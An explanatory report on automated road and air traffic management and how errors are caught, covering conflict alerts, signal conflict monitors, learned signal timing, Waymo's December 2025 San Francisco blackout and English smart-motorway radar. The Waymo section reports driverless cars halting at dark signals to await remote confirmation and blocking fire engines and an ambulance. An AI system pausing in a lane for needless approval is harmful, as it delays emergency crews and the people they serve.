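# Automated road and air traffic management, and how its errors are caught

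## How road and air traffic are managed, and what can watch the machines

Traffic management fits vehicles or aircraft into limited space without collisions and with as little delay as possible. On roads, it covers timing traffic lights, setting speed limits on electronic motorway signs and responding to crashes and breakdowns. In the air, it ranges from planning for a holiday season to instructing one airliner to turn away from another. Software now does much of the routine calculation, such as how many seconds of green a side street gets, when a delayed flight may take off and whether two aircraft on their present courses will pass too close. People set the goals and deal with unusual situations, and a person or another system has to catch the software's errors.

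### Air traffic, from a week ahead to the last minute

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divided collision prevention into three layers in an operational concept it presented to a conference in 2003. The first is planning, which keeps too many aircraft from reaching the same airspace at once. The second is separation, the minimum distance between aircraft, for example 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically, which an air traffic controller maintains from minute to minute. The third is collision avoidance, which is used when separation has already broken down. In aviation, a conflict is a predicted loss of separation, so two aircraft can be in conflict while still many miles apart.

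Traffic managers plan how to balance flights against capacity, but they do not separate individual aircraft. The United States, Japan and Australia each run their own planning system, while Europe has a single regional centre, according to the *Air Traffic Management ATFM Toolkit a Reference for Air Navigation Service Providers* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the industry body for air traffic control organisations. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental body, runs the European centre and serves 43 states. Under its *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), planning starts a week or more before the day of flight, when staff prepare for air shows, sports events and military exercises. Over the last six days, staff match expected demand to the sectors they can open. A sector is the block of airspace that one controller or a small team handles. On the day of flight, staff adjust for weather and missing colleagues,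 and afterwards analysts compare the result with the plan.

Suppose a storm cuts the number of flights a sector can take. Traffic managers at the local control centre and the European centre discuss what to do, and they can simulate a measure before they apply it. If they cannot agree, the local unit decides. The decision is a "regulation", which sets a place, a start, an end and an hourly rate. A largely automatic program then assigns the slots. For a rate of 28 flights an hour over four hours, it creates 112 slots about two minutes apart and fills them roughly in the order in which the flights would reach the bottleneck. It works back from each flight's slot to a take-off time, which it sends to the airline and the departure tower two hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand. It then searches for a better slot every minute. Nobody approves the individual times, though staff can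 change one by hand.

In September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART, another tool for traffic managers, around Washington. It combines about 200 streams of data to predict congestion. In November the agency announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centres, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. Each facility's management decides whether to act on a recommendation, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

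In the ICAO concept, a controller detects a conflict, works out a solution, passes it to the aircraft, and checks that the aircraft carries it out. Software helps mostly with detection. An aerospace engineer wrote for CNN in 2024 that the displays combine radar, position reports from the aircraft, weather and flight plans, while other functions flag possible conflicts and suggest a landing sequence. The controller still chooses the turn or climb and gives the instruction by radio. Sectors range from a few cubic miles near a busy airport to more than 30,000 cubic miles where traffic is light. When a sector fills up, a second controller joins or the sector is split in two. Supervisors watch the flow across sectors and look out for emergencies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes this role in its worked example on air traffic control.

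More ambitious tools exist, but few direct live traffic. In CANSO's *Automate to illuminate*, Lea Sophie Trampitsch-Vink of the Austrian provider Austro Control writes that a few providers are using tools to forecast traffic complexity and support decisions in "shadow trials and early operations". In a shadow trial, a new system runs on live data, but its output does not affect traffic. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, wants software to run certain phases of flight by itself, under human supervision, by 2045.

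Safety nets are automatic warnings that act in the last two minutes before a possible collision, when normal control has already failed. The main one on the ground is short-term conflict alert, a program that projects the tracks of aircraft forward and warns the controller when two of them are about to lose separation, or already have. EUROCONTROL (2017), in its guidelines for this alert, explains that it is needed because human attention is selective, and a controller who has formed a picture of the traffic can overlook the one pair of aircraft that does not fit. Detection is fully automatic, but the controller must assess the alert without delay and decide what to do about it. The guidelines also tell providers to ignore the alert when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take, so that they don't use the extra safety margin to fit in more flights. If the aircraft get closer still,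 equipment on board can instruct the pilots directly to climb or descend.

### The same time scales on the road

Drivers keep their own distance from one another, with no equivalent of an air traffic controller, and the authorities manage the flow of traffic. The slowest layer of this management is the network plan, in which engineers set signal timings for groups of junctions so that a column of cars meets one green light after another. A plan stays in force until someone revises it. *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control*, an older brochure from the US Department of Transportation, recommends retiming signals at least every two to three years, and more often where traffic changes quickly.

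Signal timing works in seconds and minutes. The signal controller, which runs a set of lights, follows a plan and can lengthen or shorten a green when detectors register waiting cars. In a simple network, the plan changes by time of day. A traffic-responsive system picks among stored plans according to measured traffic, while an adaptive system adjusts the timings themselves across a whole network (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2017). Los Angeles built its own adaptive system. When the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) was first promoting adaptive systems, it estimated that they ran less than 1 percent of American signals. That figure is old, but many signals follow plans that a person wrote. People also decide what the system should favour, such as buses, pedestrians or the main road, and how far the timings may move. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* adds the duties of recording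 every timing change, watching traffic from a control room and answering complaints.

Incident alarms are the nearest road equivalent to air traffic safety nets. Radar or cameras detect a stopped vehicle on a fast road, and an operator checks the picture, closes a lane and sends help. Unlike an air traffic safety net, an incident alarm usually sounds after the danger has begun.

### How these systems go wrong

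Any of these layers can produce a silent error, a wrong output that looks normal, so the system keeps running and no alarm sounds. If someone enters 28 flights an hour for a sector that can take 18, the slot program will produce 112 evenly spaced slots over four hours instead of 72. A missed detection is a real danger for which the monitor gives no alarm. For example, conflict alert works only for aircraft whose transponders (the radio sets that answer radar) report their altitude, so an aircraft without a transponder can cross an airliner's path without triggering an alert. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no danger, such as when a radar reflection makes a phantom aircraft appear next to a real one.

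The remaining kind of error is a shutdown. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that on the Monday in September 2026 when SMART went live, a railway construction crew cut a fibre line in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. A paused flight schedule is a fail-safe state, which a system enters when it detects a fault. Flashing red lights at a junction are another. Everyone notices a shutdown, but it causes delays. It is also only as safe as the state the system enters. When traffic lights go dark, for example, drivers must work out among themselves who has priority.

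EUROCONTROL's guidelines distinguish two kinds of unwanted alarm. A "false alert" results from a fault such as the phantom aircraft. A "nuisance alert" occurs when the program follows its rules correctly but the controller has no use for the warning, as when two military jets deliberately fly in formation, closer together than the rules allow. The distinction matters for repair, because better radar removes phantoms but does not prevent alerts about the jets, although both kinds interrupt the controller equally.

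### Who or what can notice

A monitor is a person or device that checks another system's output and can warn, block or shut down. The strictest arrangement requires a person to approve every action. With SMART, for example, a recommendation passes through FAA specialists and a national command centre before it reaches the facility that may use it. This suits slow decisions but would be useless for a program that revises slots every minute. It is also poor at catching silent errors, because the person approving an output needs some reason to doubt it.

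When a system acts too fast for a person to approve each action, the person watches for exceptions. The operator of a city traffic centre lets the signals run and steps in when something looks odd. There are few such operators. Around 2009, according to FHWA's *Arterial Management Program*, Seattle, with 600,000 people, had one supervisor and two operators, and Denver had no dedicated staff. Operators cannot watch every junction, so they rely on cameras, alarms and complaints phoned in by the public. Air traffic control is better staffed, but according to the conflict-alert guidelines, controllers can trust a tool too much or too little, and people look for information that supports a decision they have already made.

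A simple independent monitor, which shares no software, data or hardware with the system it checks, or as little of them as possible, does not have this weakness. The simplest example is a device in the roadside cabinet, next to the signal controller. It checks which lamps are lit and forces the junction to flashing lights if two crossing movements have green at once, which traffic engineers call a conflict. The device contains no model of traffic, so little in it can go wrong, but for the same reason it does nothing about a signal plan that keeps a side street waiting for ten minutes.

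A second program can check far more, but its independence depends on how much it shares with the first. EUROCONTROL's guidelines describe conflict alert as "independent alerting logic". That logic is separate from the controller's reasoning, but it uses the same processed radar tracks that feed the controller's screen, and the alert appears on that screen, so a fault in the tracks can mislead both. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003) is stricter about the last layer, collision avoidance, which must not depend on components that serve separation because it has to work when they fail. Equipment aboard aircraft comes closer to meeting this requirement because it exchanges signals directly with other aircraft, though it still needs their transponders. A single fault that disables both a system and its backup is called a common-cause failure, and the place to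 look for one is in the parts they share.

Second programs also check for human mistakes. Before an aircraft begins to climb or descend, an improved conflict alert reads the altitude the pilots have selected on their autopilot. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, this can expose an unsafe instruction that a controller gave by mistake, or a correct one that the pilots misheard.

The European slot system has a simpler check, which compares planned flights with radar data. If a flight was due to leave at 09:00 and radar doesn't show it, the program delays its expected departure by five minutes, three times, and at 09:17 suspends the flight until the airline or the controllers send a new time. Without this step, a flight that never left would still be counted in the traffic forecast. If radar data from a whole area stop arriving, the check switches itself off for that area. Otherwise it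 would presumably suspend every flight there, so the designers accepted some missed detections to avoid many false alarms.

Audits take place after the traffic has passed. EUROCONTROL's guidelines advise providers to record every conflict alert and judge whether it was justified. Unjustified alerts help engineers tune the program, and justified ones can reveal badly designed airspace. The record does not include conflicts the program missed, so analysts have to look for those in the radar and voice recordings. On roads, FHWA has compared continuous performance measures from the signals with the traditional cycle of monitoring and retiming. Continuous measures can reveal a problem sooner, whereas a plan that nobody reviews for three years can be wrong for that long. Trampitsch-Vink calls for the same vigilance towards software that learns from data, which can "drift" as traffic stops resembling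 the data it was trained on.

### Why most alarms are false

Most of these monitors depend on alarms, and when dangerous events are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 situations a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its detection rate, the share of dangerous situations that set it off, is 95%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless situations that set it off, is 1%. On an average day it catches 9.5 of the 10 dangers, so it misses one every two days. It also raises about 100 false alarms from the other 9,990 situations, so only about 9% of its roughly 109 daily alarms are real. The operator gets an alarm about every 13 minutes and a real one about every two and a half hours.

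In general, if *p* is the share of situations that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The trouble lies in *p*. For every dangerous situation there are 999 harmless ones, and each of them is a chance for a false alarm. Changing one figure at a time shows what helps:

| Detector | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Missed dangers a day | Share of alarms that are real |
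|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 100 | 0 | 9% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 49% |
| Only 1 danger a day | 0.95 | 100 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Two such detectors must agree | 9 | 1 | 1 | 90% |

Detecting more of the real dangers hardly changes the share of alarms that are false. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold lowers that share to about half. If traffic becomes safer and dangers become ten times rarer, 99 alarms in 100 are false, even though the detector is unchanged. Requiring two detectors to agree would, in theory, greatly reduce false alarms but double the number of missed dangers. This calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are unrelated. If both use the same radar, one phantom aircraft can set off both.

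In practice there is also a trade-off between *d* and *f*. A conflict alert that looks further ahead gives the controller more time, but its predictions of the aircraft's paths are less certain, so it gives more warnings about aircraft that would have stayed safely apart anyway. The SESAR Joint Undertaking says the airspace around airports needs special tuning, because aircraft there fly closer together and turn more often. EUROCONTROL's guidelines say that providers should not expect the program to catch every relevant conflict in good time, since the settings needed to do so would give the controller too many nuisance alerts. The guidelines also allow providers to switch the alert off for a military exercise area or a formation flight, provided that all the controllers concerned know about it. While the alert is off for an area, real conflicts there will not trigger it either.

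## Traffic signals: the monitor in the roadside cabinet and the San Francisco power cut of 2025

The equipment that runs a set of traffic lights usually sits in a metal cabinet beside the road. The U.S. Access Board describes a typical American cabinet as containing a signal controller, vehicle detectors, load switches and a conflict monitor. The controller selects which movements get green, and the load switches turn the current to the lamps on and off accordingly. The conflict monitor is an independent device that switches the junction to flashing lights when crossing movements have green at the same time. It detects these conflicts by measuring the voltages on the wires to the lamps and comparing them with a stored table of permitted combinations.

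NEMA, the association of American electrical equipment manufacturers, writes the standards for these cabinets. Its older standard, TS 1, uses the name conflict monitor. The newer standard, TS 2, replaces the conflict monitor with a malfunction management unit, which also exchanges data with the signal controller over a digital link. The current edition of TS 2 is *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2021).

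### What the monitor measures

A monitor has numbered channels, one for each group of lamps that always change together. Eberle Design's *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, the manual for a small TS 1 model with three channels, lists four inputs per channel: green, yellow, red and the pedestrian "walk" signal. The monitor takes its readings at the terminals where the wires run out to the street, so if a load switch sticks on, it registers the extra green even though the signal controller gave the right command.

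The same manufacturer's *NEMA TS-1 Operation Manual* (EDI, 2017) gives the timing. Conflicting signals that last less than 200 milliseconds must not trigger the monitor, and those that last more than 450 must. In practice it reacts after about 350 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels about 5 metres. The lower limit presumably prevents harmless overlaps, such as one lamp fading as the next comes on, from shutting down a working junction.

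A fixed time limit can miss a repeating fault, however. A faulty switch might light a green for 100 milliseconds about every 200 milliseconds. Each pulse is too short to count as a conflict, so the fault could continue indefinitely while drivers saw a flickering green. EDI added a second test that combines such pulses into one event and responds in 1 to 10.4 seconds, depending on their length and frequency.

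Other checks cover a single approach. If a channel has no green, yellow or red, drivers on that approach see dark lamps while the cross street may have green. The monitor treats this as a missing red, although Eberle Design's units do not respond to gaps of up to 700 milliseconds. The check works only while a separate "red enable" input is active. Another check detects two colours at once on the same approach. Eberle Design's *SmartMonitor MMU2-16LE Series User manual*, for a TS 2 unit, also lists checks on the minimum time for yellow, and for yellow plus the red that follows it before the next green. The conflict table would not catch a yellow that is too short for approaching drivers to stop.

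When any of these checks fails, a relay in the monitor overrides normal control and sets the lamps flashing. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual* says that malfunction flash should be red in every direction, so all drivers must stop and then take turns. The TS 1 monitor keeps the signals flashing until someone presses a button or sends a reset signal. National rules quoted by the Institute of Transportation Engineers then call for about six seconds of steady red in every direction before the first green, so that no driver setting off from the flashing red hits a car that has just got a green.

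### One junction's table

In this example, a side street crosses a main road that runs east to west, and there is a pedestrian crossing on the western arm of the main road. Traffic drives on the right. The monitor needs five channels: A for eastbound traffic going straight, B for westbound traffic going straight, C for the green arrow that lets eastbound drivers turn left, D for the side street and E for the pedestrians.

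| | B: westbound | C: eastbound left turn | D: side street | E: pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: eastbound | allowed | allowed | conflict | conflict |
| B: westbound | | conflict | conflict | conflict |
| C: eastbound left turn | | | conflict | conflict |
| D: side street | | | | allowed |

Five channels make ten pairs. Three of these pairs may be green together, and the other seven must trigger the monitor if they are. The paths of an allowed pair can still cross. D and E are allowed together because drivers turning out of the side street must give way to people on the crossing, and an engineer has judged that they will.

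With *n* channels there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a 16-channel monitor has 120 entries, and someone has to set each one correctly for that junction.

If a technician wrongly marks A and B as a conflict, the junction starts flashing the first time both directions get green, probably within a minute or two of being switched on. If the technician wrongly marks B and C as allowed, the junction works normally for years, because the signal controller still keeps the left-turn arrow and the oncoming green apart. This mistake is dangerous only if a second fault lights both, because the monitor then won't trip. Normal use doesn't reveal it, so someone has to check the table against a drawing of the junction or deliberately feed each forbidden pair into the monitor and see whether it trips.

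Some signal controllers can partly check the monitor's settings. The manufacturer Econolite (2021) specifies a display that compares them with the copy in the controller. This would expose a monitor that a crew had brought from another junction without changing its table, but not an error that someone had entered in both places. The comparison is useful only if different people prepare the two tables, or at least work from the junction rather than from each other's files.

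### Faults that leave the lamps lawful

The monitor responds to unsafe combinations of lamps, but a junction can fail badly without producing one. Many signals depend on vehicle detectors, often wire loops under the road surface. The *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* describes fully detector-driven operation, in which the signal controller skips a movement if nobody is waiting for it. A green lasts at least its minimum time, and each passing car extends it by a few seconds, up to a maximum.

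If the loop on the side street breaks and stops detecting cars, the signal controller treats the street as empty and skips its green every time, so drivers there may wait at a red indefinitely. If the loop is stuck "on", the side street gets its maximum green every cycle, even when it is empty. The monitor does not intervene in either case, because each green is legal.

The signal controller can check for these faults itself. Ohio Department of Transportation's *733 Traffic Signal Controller Material* requires it to log detectors that call constantly or not at all. It is hard to choose how long the controller should wait before it logs a fault. A detector on a country lane may correctly register nothing all night, so a one-hour limit would produce many false alarms, but a one-day limit would leave drivers stuck through a whole rush hour. The log also helps only if somebody reads it or the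 system sends an alert.

A badly chosen plan is harder still to detect, because all the equipment works. Suppose the lights repeat every 90 seconds and give a side street 15 seconds of green. If one car crosses the stop line every two seconds during green, about 300 cars can leave the street in an hour. If a new housing estate raises the traffic to 400 cars an hour, the queue grows by 100 cars in an hour, but neither the monitor nor the detector log records a fault. The problem goes unnoticed until a driver complains or an engineer compares arrivals with departures.

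### Signal timing that a program learns

Researchers want to replace hand-written plans with programs that adjust to the traffic they measure. In reinforcement learning, the program develops its own timing rule by trial and error in a simulator. Every few seconds it receives a description of the junction, typically the length of each queue and the state of the lights, and chooses an action, such as keeping the present green or switching to another. The simulator advances the traffic and returns a score, which is usually worse the longer vehicles wait. The program then adjusts its rule to make actions that led to good scores more likely. After many simulated days, engineers can stop the learning and use the resulting rule.

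Designers can leave illegal combinations out of such a program's options, so it doesn't have to learn that crossing greens are dangerous. American signal controllers commonly arrange eight movements in two "rings" of four. One movement from each ring may have green at a time, and a "barrier" separates the movements of the main road from those of the side street, so both rings must cross it together. This leaves eight of the 28 possible pairs. The program picks one of the eight, and ordinary code enforces the minimum greens and inserts the yellow and all-red intervals. The conflict monitor stays in the cabinet and works as before, because it measures voltages regardless of who or what chose the green.

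*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises earlier studies that replace this structure with simplified timing, and trains a program on the full eight-movement arrangement. In a simulation of one junction under several levels of traffic, the program cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned signal that responds to detectors. The paper says several challenges remain before such programs are ready for the street, including how well a trained program handles traffic unlike its training data.

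*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports larger gains, also in simulation at a single junction. Its program set the length of each green within realistic limits and reduced delay by 46 percent against a fixed plan and 34 percent against a detector-driven one. The result held across five training runs with different random starting points, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. However, the simulation had no neighbouring junctions, and on a real street, clearing one junction's queue faster may only bring the cars to the next red light sooner.

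Neither result can show the errors that appear when a program moves from the simulator to the street. *Sim2Signal* (2026) tests for these errors, in some cases by adding delay to the control of the signals. At a junction labelled Tempe, a program transferred without adaptation scored 522 with the shortest delay and 729 with the longest, on a measure where lower is better. A method designed to allow for the delay scored 26 and 112. MaxPressure, a conventional formula that gives priority to movements with long queues and free road beyond them, also did badly, scoring 415 with the shortest delay. The problem therefore seems to be acting on out-of-date information, which would affect hand-written rules as well as learned ones.

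People still have to check what the program was rewarded for. Suppose a new rule saves 5 seconds for each of 1,000 drivers on the main road but delays each of 20 drivers on the side street by an extra 2 minutes. The main road saves 5,000 seconds and the side street loses 2,400, so average delay falls by about two and a half seconds per driver. A program that minimises average delay will learn this rule, and a report that gives only the average will show an improvement. Reporting delay for each movement, as the eight-movement study does, would reveal the side street's loss. Limiting how long a red light can last would prevent it. A broken detector causes the same trouble for a learned program as for an older signal, because both set their timing without counting the cars it misses.

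### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Flashing red is a fail-safe state, but it needs electricity. If the mains supply fails and the cabinet has no battery, the lamps go dark and the monitor cannot make them flash. Drivers should then treat the junction as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and takes turns. This keeps most people safe, but it moves fewer cars than a working signal and depends on each driver being able to judge when to go.

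On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, later reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops. In some cases, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistance worker before proceeding, and it stays where it is until the answer arrives. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution in the early days of its service, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which the company published three days after the outage.

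The first signals failed around noon, and according to the filing the arrangement worked without notable problems until late afternoon. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to call some cars back because its own depots had also lost power. Around 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service and began parking its cars or sending them back to base.

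Emergency crews had already run into the problem by then. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, records three cases. When the first fire engine reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking traffic, and firefighters had to move it to make room for other engines. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car and arrived 40 minutes late. Shortly afterwards, another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a building fire near Chinatown.

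Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually messaged the chief executive himself, starting at 5:46 p.m. with a message about the fire engine (Mass Transit, 2026). She replied at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations he had named had been clear since before 7, and that her staff should have told him so.

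Waymo and the city counted different things. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the outage area, and said that over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, someone had to fetch the car in 63 cases. The authority's summary also mistakenly says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, counting each stop as a separate car. On average, each of the 829 cars stopped about twice. The city identified 42 incidents from calls and staff reports, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven involved blocked public transport, and one bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes.

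Neither count isolates the effect of the dark signals. Waymo's total includes stops in ordinary congestion and behind other vehicles. The city's total is surely too low, since its employees were busy with the emergency and often did not write reports. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, which suggests that suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That figure shows that most crossings ended well, but it is a poor measure of blocked junctions, because a car that waited ten minutes for permission and then crossed would presumably count as a success.

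CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports another explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing does not mention this and gives the volume of requests as the cause. The difference affects the remedy, because extra staff would not help a car that could not reach them.

### The arithmetic of the remote staff

Waymo's remote workers wait in a common pool, answer a request from whichever car sends one, and then return to the pool. They do not watch the cars continuously. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo put the number on duty worldwide at about 70 for 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43. Those figures date from February, two months after the outage. Pooling lets a small staff serve many cars as long as few of them need help at the same time.

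The average number of busy staff is the number of cars times the requests each car sends per minute times the minutes each request takes. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), seven companies answered a written inquiry from Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often its remote staff step in. The following table therefore assumes request rates for a fleet of 800 cars. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2026), Waymo says a request typically takes only seconds, so the last column shows a shorter handling time as well.

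| Each car sends a request once every | Requests per minute | Staff busy at 1 minute each | Staff busy at 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 3.3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 80 | 27 |

On a normal day, about three people could handle requests from the whole fleet, with a few more in reserve for when many arrive at once. If dark signals cause each car to request help every ten minutes, the same fleet needs 80 people, 24 times as many.

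With fewer than 80 workers, the queue grows only up to a point, because a waiting car sends no further requests. Suppose each of the 800 cars drives for nine minutes, sends a request and needs one minute of a worker's time. With 70 workers, the system settles down with 70 cars being helped and about 100 waiting, each for nearly a minute and a half. With 40 workers, the wait is ten minutes, seven times as long. Each car then spends only nine of every 20 minutes driving, and at any moment 400 cars are standing still, waiting for a worker.

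The staff on duty also served Waymo's other cities, so they could not all have been available to San Francisco. But at 20 seconds a request, 27 people would have been enough even at the highest rate in the table. Since responses did slow down, either requests came more often than that, each took longer than usual, or fewer people were available. Waymo has not published the figures needed to determine which.

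The pool fails in this way because it relies on cars needing help at different times, for unrelated reasons such as a double-parked lorry in one street and a burst water main in another. A power cut makes hundreds of cars need help for the same reason within the same few hours. This was a common-cause failure, in which one fire disabled the traffic signals and also overloaded the people who were there to help cars that could not interpret them. Each stopped car then added to the congestion, which can produce more unusual situations and more requests. Operators who respond to stopped-vehicle alarms on motorways face a similar risk in bad weather, when many alarms arrive together.

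Most of the requests were probably also false alarms in the sense of the previous section. The car was already designed to handle a dark signal, and the worker would usually have told it to go ahead. An unnecessary confirmation took a few seconds when requests were rare, but during the outage it could delay an ambulance by 40 minutes.

### What Waymo changed, and what regulators asked for

By the end of January, Waymo had made two technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now sets off an internal alert, so that managers can act sooner than on 20 December, when nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of the service. The company can also mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars. At a city hearing on 2 March, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff about dead signals (ABC7 San Francisco,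 *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The second change lowers the request rate in the table, which helps far more than hiring. But some of the confirmations must have caught real mistakes, or at least Waymo once thought they might, and those mistakes will now go unchecked. A dark junction with a police officer directing traffic by hand is an obvious test, and San Francisco had several that night. The alert goes off only after a surge has begun, and it is useful only if someone then has the authority to pull cars off the road quickly.

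Waymo apologised at the hearing for its poor communication and said it had increased training for its hotline staff, but it declined to say when it would expand its capacity to respond. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company said it had not stopped the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the roughly 50 minutes on hold with the 30 seconds that a recent state law allows. The hotline had also failed before the blackout. According to the city's filing, dispatchers made five calls over 38 minutes without result one day in June 2025, and the mayor had to send a text message then too.

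Outside experts disagreed with Waymo about whether better procedures were enough. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted companies to prove that they could cope with an earthquake. Engineers classify a driverless car partly by whether it can reach a fail-safe state, called a "minimal risk condition", without human help. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the definition of this condition needs a minimum standard. On this view, a car that merely pauses in a traffic lane until someone replies has not reached a safe state. Even if stopping there is cautious for the passenger, it can endanger a patient in an ambulance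 behind the car.

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and public data on the number, length and location of stops. Waymo told the same regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. It voluntarily released the total of 1,593 stops but treated its stop data as confidential, so the city still cannot work out how long each junction stayed blocked or which fire stations were nearby.

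Waymo cars were part of another traffic jam during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies. Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) described proposed federal standards to keep such cars from blocking emergency crews. The changes Waymo made after the December power cut deal with dark signals and would do little for cars that stall in a crowd for some other reason.

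Meanwhile, Waymo was applying to expand to more of California. San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the December outage and the danger of cars stopping on its tram tracks. In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for its procedures during operational disruptions, and on 14 August they approved the expansion. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) set the objection aside on procedural grounds, because staff could judge only whether the passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for judging whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

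## England's motorways: stopped-vehicle alarms and wrongly timed speed cameras

Most motorways have a hard shoulder, a strip beside the traffic lanes where a driver can stop after a breakdown. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main A roads, has turned this strip into a permanent traffic lane on some motorways and built emergency areas at intervals instead. A driver who cannot reach one may have to stop in a lane where other vehicles are travelling at 70 mph. A person or an automated system then has to notice the car, warn the drivers behind it and close the lane.

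These "all lane running" roads are one type of smart motorway. England has 446 miles of smart motorway, about a tenth of National Highways' network, according to the *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) by the company's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

Roadside detectors called MIDAS measure the speed and density of traffic, and software lowers the speed limit on the overhead signs when traffic slows. Radar looks for stopped vehicles and reports them to the control-room software, DYNAC. Operators in regional centres can see the whole carriageway through cameras and can also change the signs, including the red X that closes a lane. Drivers respond to the signs, the detectors measure the resulting traffic, and the cycle repeats. Enforcement cameras give drivers a reason to obey, because the police can prosecute those who exceed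 the displayed limit or ignore a red X.

### What happens when a car stops

Suppose a car breaks down in the left-hand lane. The radar detects that it has stopped and sends an alert, often several. The software combines alerts from the same place into one alarm, and the operator uses a camera to check whether a car has really stopped. The operator then closes the lane with a red X and sends a traffic officer. The signs are the car's main protection until the officer arrives, which took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds in December 2025.

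National Highways sets three requirements for the radar, which it tests on each stretch of road, or scheme, once a year:

| | Required | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | at least 80% | 86% | 85% |
| Alerts that are false | under 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to raise an alert | 20 seconds or less | 12.9 seconds | 16.2 seconds |
| Schemes tested | | 12 | 25 |
| Stops seen on camera | | 476 | 926 |

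Reviewers go through 24 hours of recorded camera footage, note every vehicle that stops, except those in queues, and check whether the radar reported it. The footage does not depend on the radar, so it can reveal stopped vehicles that the radar missed.

In its first yearly assessment, in 2022, ORR found that roadside equipment was out of service too often, and National Highways responded with a £105 million renewal programme. The company tested the radar on 21 schemes in 2023, 12 in 2024 and all 25 in 2025. It tested fewer in 2024 because it had switched off much of the equipment while it built 151 more emergency areas. ORR therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from year-to-year changes.

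In 2025 the radar missed 140 of the 926 stops. It detected 88 percent of the rest within 20 seconds, so about three in four of all stops produced an alert in that time. Detection took 16 seconds on average, during which a vehicle at 70 mph travels about 500 metres, and the operator can start responding only after that. The test also counts stops in emergency areas, so some of the missed vehicles were in less danger than others.

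Results for individual schemes are based on small numbers of stops. On one part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the radar detected 22 of 29 stops, or 76 percent, and two more detections would have met the requirement. But this scheme had also fallen short in 2023 and 2024, and three failures in a row are harder to explain by chance. National Highways attributed the first two to separate equipment faults, since repaired.

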